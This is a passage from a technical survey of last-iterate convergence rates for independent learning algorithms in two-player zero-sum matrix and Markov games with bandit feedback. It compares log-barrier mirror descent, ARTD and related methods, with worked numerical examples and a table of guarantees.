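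The scheme matters mainly because it shows that the bounds are tight. It still requires averaging, and the players need a shared random seed so that they learn in the same rounds.

### The log barrier

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) proved the first last-iterate rate for independent learners with bandit feedback, t^(−1/8), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. They used multiplicative weights with an entropy reward that fades over time. To keep the loss estimates from becoming too large, they added t^(−3/8) to the probability in the denominator, which biases the estimates. *The Harder Path* also gives an entropy method with unbiased estimates, which reaches T^(−1/4) at a round T chosen in advance but has a weaker guarantee before then.

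Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, reached t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, in every round and without a shared seed. Their method is mirror descent with the log barrier, −Σ ln x(i), in place of the entropy function. It uses the barrier both to measure divergence and, multiplied by a small τ, as a penalty in the game itself. The update for each action is

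1/x⁺(i) = (1 − ητ)/x(i) + η·(loss estimate for i) + λ,

where the player chooses λ so that the new probabilities sum to one.

This update limits the damage from a very large estimate. Suppose a player with η = 0.01 chooses an action that has probability 0.001 and loses 1, so the estimated loss is 1,000. Ignoring the penalty, the log barrier raises 1/x from 1,000 to 1,010, which lowers the probability x by about 1%. Multiplicative weights would multiply the probability by e^(−10), reducing it to about 5 in 100 million. The player would almost never try the action again, even if the loss was bad luck.

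The penalty also keeps the player exploring. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, each action's expected loss g(i) satisfies

x(i)·(g(i) − c) = τ

for some constant c below every g(i). If τ = 0.001, an action that is worse than the best by 0.1 has a probability of about 1%. With an entropy reward of the same strength, it would be e^(−100) times as likely as the best action. Adding the equation over a player's A actions shows that its expected loss exceeds c by Aτ, so it could gain at most Aτ by switching to its best action. The bias in the gap is therefore at most τ times the two players' total number of actions.

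Fiegel and colleagues let τ shrink like t^(−1/4) and η like t^(−3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor in τ. Let U be the squared length of F for the penalised game, measured in a geometry set by the barrier and ignoring the part blocked by the constraints. In outline, one round gives

expected new U ≤ (1 − 1/t)U + a constant times t^(−3/2).

The product ητ, of order 1/t, determines the reduction in U, and the noise adds a term of order η². By the inequality, U falls like 1/√t, so its square root falls like t^(−1/4), as fast as τ.

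Earlier proofs tracked the distance to the penalised game's equilibrium, which moves as τ shrinks. With an entropy penalty, this equilibrium can approach its limit too slowly when an equilibrium strategy of the original game gives some action zero probability. Measuring the length of F avoids tracking the moving equilibrium. The theorem's bound on the gap holds in all rounds simultaneously, with any chosen probability below one. Fiegel and colleagues don't calculate the bound's constants, which they expect to be large in theory but reasonable in practice. They also extend the method to games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker, and get the same rate.

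### The hitting-time assumption

In a stochastic game, a player can learn about a state only by visiting it. The results for a single run of play therefore use Wei and colleagues' assumption that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L, whatever stationary policies the players use.

This holds, for example, if the game has ten states and, whatever the players do, a 1% chance in each round of moving to a state chosen uniformly at random. The chance of moving to any given state is then at least 0.001 per round, so L is at most 1,000.

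A game with two states, a hall and a vault, can violate the assumption. Play moves from the hall to the vault only if both players choose "open", and returns to the hall after one round. If either player never chooses "open", play never reaches the vault, so no finite L exists. Exploration doesn't restore the assumption, because the assumption must hold for all policies, not just those the learners use. Exploration would also be slow, since two players who each choose "open" 1% of the time reach the vault about once in 10,000 rounds. Any game with a state that play cannot leave also violates the assumption.

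Even when the assumption holds, L can be very large. In a corridor of 20 states, for example, the right action might always lead one state forward, while a wrong action does so with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads back to the start. Players who always choose a wrong action would then need about 10¹⁹ rounds to reach the end.

### Three earlier guarantees

Wei and colleagues combine OG with a slow critic and long batches of rounds in which the policies stay fixed. The average gap over t rounds is then of order t^(−1/8). The same rate holds for the final policies, but the number of rounds required then also grows like 1/C¹⁰, where C is the game-dependent constant in their last-iterate bound. The players need a shared timetable and a bound on L, which they use to choose the batch length.

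*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the gradient step with a smoothed best response. Each player keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the value of its action a in state s. In every round, it moves its policy a small fraction of the way towards probabilities proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ). After a fixed number of rounds, it updates its estimate of each state's value using q and its current policy, then starts again with the new values.

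Because the players estimate these values separately, one player's estimated gain need not equal the other's estimated loss, so the matrix games they are learning are no longer exactly zero-sum. The proof shows that each update of the values shrinks this mismatch by a factor of γ, apart from errors in q.

The exponential also causes an exploration problem. With γ = 0.9, τ = 0.1, two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the method guarantees each action a probability of only about e^(−200). The original bound on the number of rounds is therefore exponential in 1/τ. Choosing a uniformly random action with probability τ raises the minimum probability to 0.05 and makes the bound polynomial. The expected gap of the final policies then falls like t^(−1/8). The theorem requires that play can reach every state under every pair of policies, and it excludes games in which some pair of deterministic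 policies makes visits to the states periodic.

Cai and colleagues removed the batches and the separate loops. At each visit to a state, the players take one step of their matrix-game method and slightly adjust the state's value estimate. They leave the entropy reward out of this estimate, so neither player needs to know the other's entropy, which some earlier regularised methods required. The bound holds in every round and doesn't require knowing L. For any fixed ν > 0, the gap falls like t^(−1/(9+ν)). A smaller ν gives a faster rate, but the bound also contains L^(2+1/ν), which rises from L³ at ν = 1 to L¹² at ν = 0.1.

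They also prove a weaker result, path convergence, that doesn't need the hitting-time assumption. At each state that play visits, they compute the gap as if both players would follow equilibrium policies from the next round on. The average of these gaps falls like t^(−1/10). If play rarely enters the vault, this guarantees little about the policies there, and an opponent who managed to enter it might find them easy to exploit.

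### Adaptive Regularized TD Learning

In October 2026, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* improved the rate for stochastic games to t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, with Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD). TD stands for temporal difference, a standard way of learning values from one round to the next.

In the method of Cai and colleagues, the same value estimates average out noise and define the payoffs that the policies are learning. The first task favours fast updates and the second slow ones. ARTD keeps two estimates per state instead, a fast one z(s) and a slow one w(s). Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, obtained by multiplying values by 1 − γ. At each visit to a state s, the players observe the payment r and the next state s′, and compute the target

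Y = (1 − γ)r + γw(s′).

The average of Y for each pair of actions defines a matrix game in s.

First, each player updates its policy in s with a log-barrier step. The first player's loss is (Y − w(s))/q, where q bounds the size of Y − w(s), and the second player's loss is the negative of this. Subtracting w(s) doesn't change which action is better, but it keeps the losses small when all states have similar values. Every action also keeps a minimum probability, which falls as the penalty τ falls.

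Second, the players move z(s) a fraction κ of the way towards Y, so that z(s) averages out the noise in the targets and follows the value of their current policies.

Third, they update w, but only after play has visited every state since the last update. This prevents the payoffs in a rarely visited state from changing many times before the players can respond there. Each w(s) moves towards z(s) by β times the difference between them, with the difference capped at τ. If w(s) = 0.5, z(s) = 0.7 and τ = 0.05, then w(s) rises by 0.05β instead of 0.2β.

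Fourth, they lower τ, but do so more slowly if the value estimates lag behind. In the same example, if no other state has a larger difference, they reduce τ by only a quarter as much as they would if the difference were at most 0.05.

The duality gap of the whole game is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two errors, each taken in the worst state. The first is the duality gap of the policies in the matrix games defined by w, and the second is the difference between w and the true values of those games. The policy updates keep the first error on the order of (A + B)τ, up to logarithmic factors, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players.

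For the second, suppose w(s) is far from the value of its matrix game. Each update moves w(s) by βτ toward that value. Because of discounting, the value itself moves by at most γβτ, so the error shrinks by at least (1 − γ)βτ. The rule for τ gives this correction time to keep up.

The rate then follows by counting updates. When τ is small, β is proportional to τ⁴, and each update lowers τ by a fraction proportional to β. Reaching a given τ therefore takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ updates, each of which takes on the order of L + 1 rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the gap is

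(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4)(t + 1)^(1/4)),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues applies here too, and no independent method can improve the exponent of t in general.

Like the theorem of Wei and colleagues, this one guarantees convergence but not a practical training time. The step sizes depend on a constant c, which the theorem requires only to be small enough. If c = 0.1 were small enough, then with γ = 0.9, two actions per player and similar values in all states, τ would need about 40 billion updates to fall to 0.001. Even then, (A + B)τ/(1 − γ)² would be 0.4, in a game whose values lie between 0 and 10.

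The players have identical roles and don't need to know L or the length of the run. They do need to know γ, the set of states and how many actions the opponent has, and they must start from the same value estimates. Because both observe the same payments and states, their estimates then stay identical without communication. The estimates would differ if each player observed the payments with its own measurement error.

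### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Bound on the gap after t rounds | Which policies | Assumptions | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | t^(−1/8) | Final policies, with high probability | Hitting time, with a known bound; shared timetable | × 256 |
| Chen and colleagues | t^(−1/8) | Final policies, in expectation | Every state reachable under all policies, no fixed rhythm | × 256 |
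| Cai and colleagues | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | Policies in every round, with high probability | Hitting time, bound not needed | Just over × 512 |
| ARTD | t^(−1/4) | Policies in every round, with high probability | Hitting time, bound not needed | × 16 |

The bounds omit logarithmic factors and game-dependent constants. The first two methods require settings tuned to a target accuracy, so their guarantees apply only at the end of a run. The method of Cai and colleagues does not have this limitation, which makes it an advance even though its rate is the slowest.

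Independent learners can therefore reach an equilibrium with their current policies, using only their own payoffs, if play can always reach every state quickly enough. The last three methods in the table rely on regularisation or smoothing. The method of Wei and colleagues uses neither, but its OG steps depend on the slow critic and long batches. None of the four methods applies plain EG or OMD to the value V of the current policies.

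A positive answer to Open Problem 1 would not by itself extend this list, because the problem assumes exact gradients. With persistent noise, plain EG does not converge even in matching pennies.

### Optimistic mirror descent without a slow critic

The method in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) is closer to plain OMD. It has no slow critic, and after each episode each player updates its policy using the payoffs of its actions against the others' current policies. It also works for any number of players, and the game need not be zero-sum. But the guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies played during the run, not the last ones.

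Their main theorem is for episodes of H rounds. It uses much smaller step sizes for policies in early rounds than in later ones, because changing an early policy alters how often play visits each later state. With H = 2 and 10,000 episodes, the step sizes for the first and second rounds are about 0.005 and 0.27 times a common constant.

After T episodes, the mixture is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). In such an equilibrium, no player can gain on average by replacing its part of the mixture with a policy of its own. The rate worsens quickly in longer games. For example, when H = 10, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. For infinite-horizon discounted games, Yorulmaz and colleagues truncate the horizon, and the number of episodes needed then grows faster than any power of the inverse error but more slowly than exponentially.

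In the basic version, each player learns the exact expected cost of each of its actions. A second version uses only each player's own observed costs. The players repeat the same policies for a block of episodes to estimate the expected costs. The theorem assumes that every state has at least a minimum chance of being visited as long as the players explore.

Yorulmaz and colleagues bound regret even against policies that react to everything seen so far in the episode. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can therefore draw one of its past policies at random and be safe, up to the error in the theorem, even against an opponent who tries to identify the policy. Random draws were unsafe in the example adapted from Raghavan because the opponent could work out from the first payoff which policy it was facing. The player still has to store every policy from the run, and the theorem doesn't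 rule out that the current policies keep circling.
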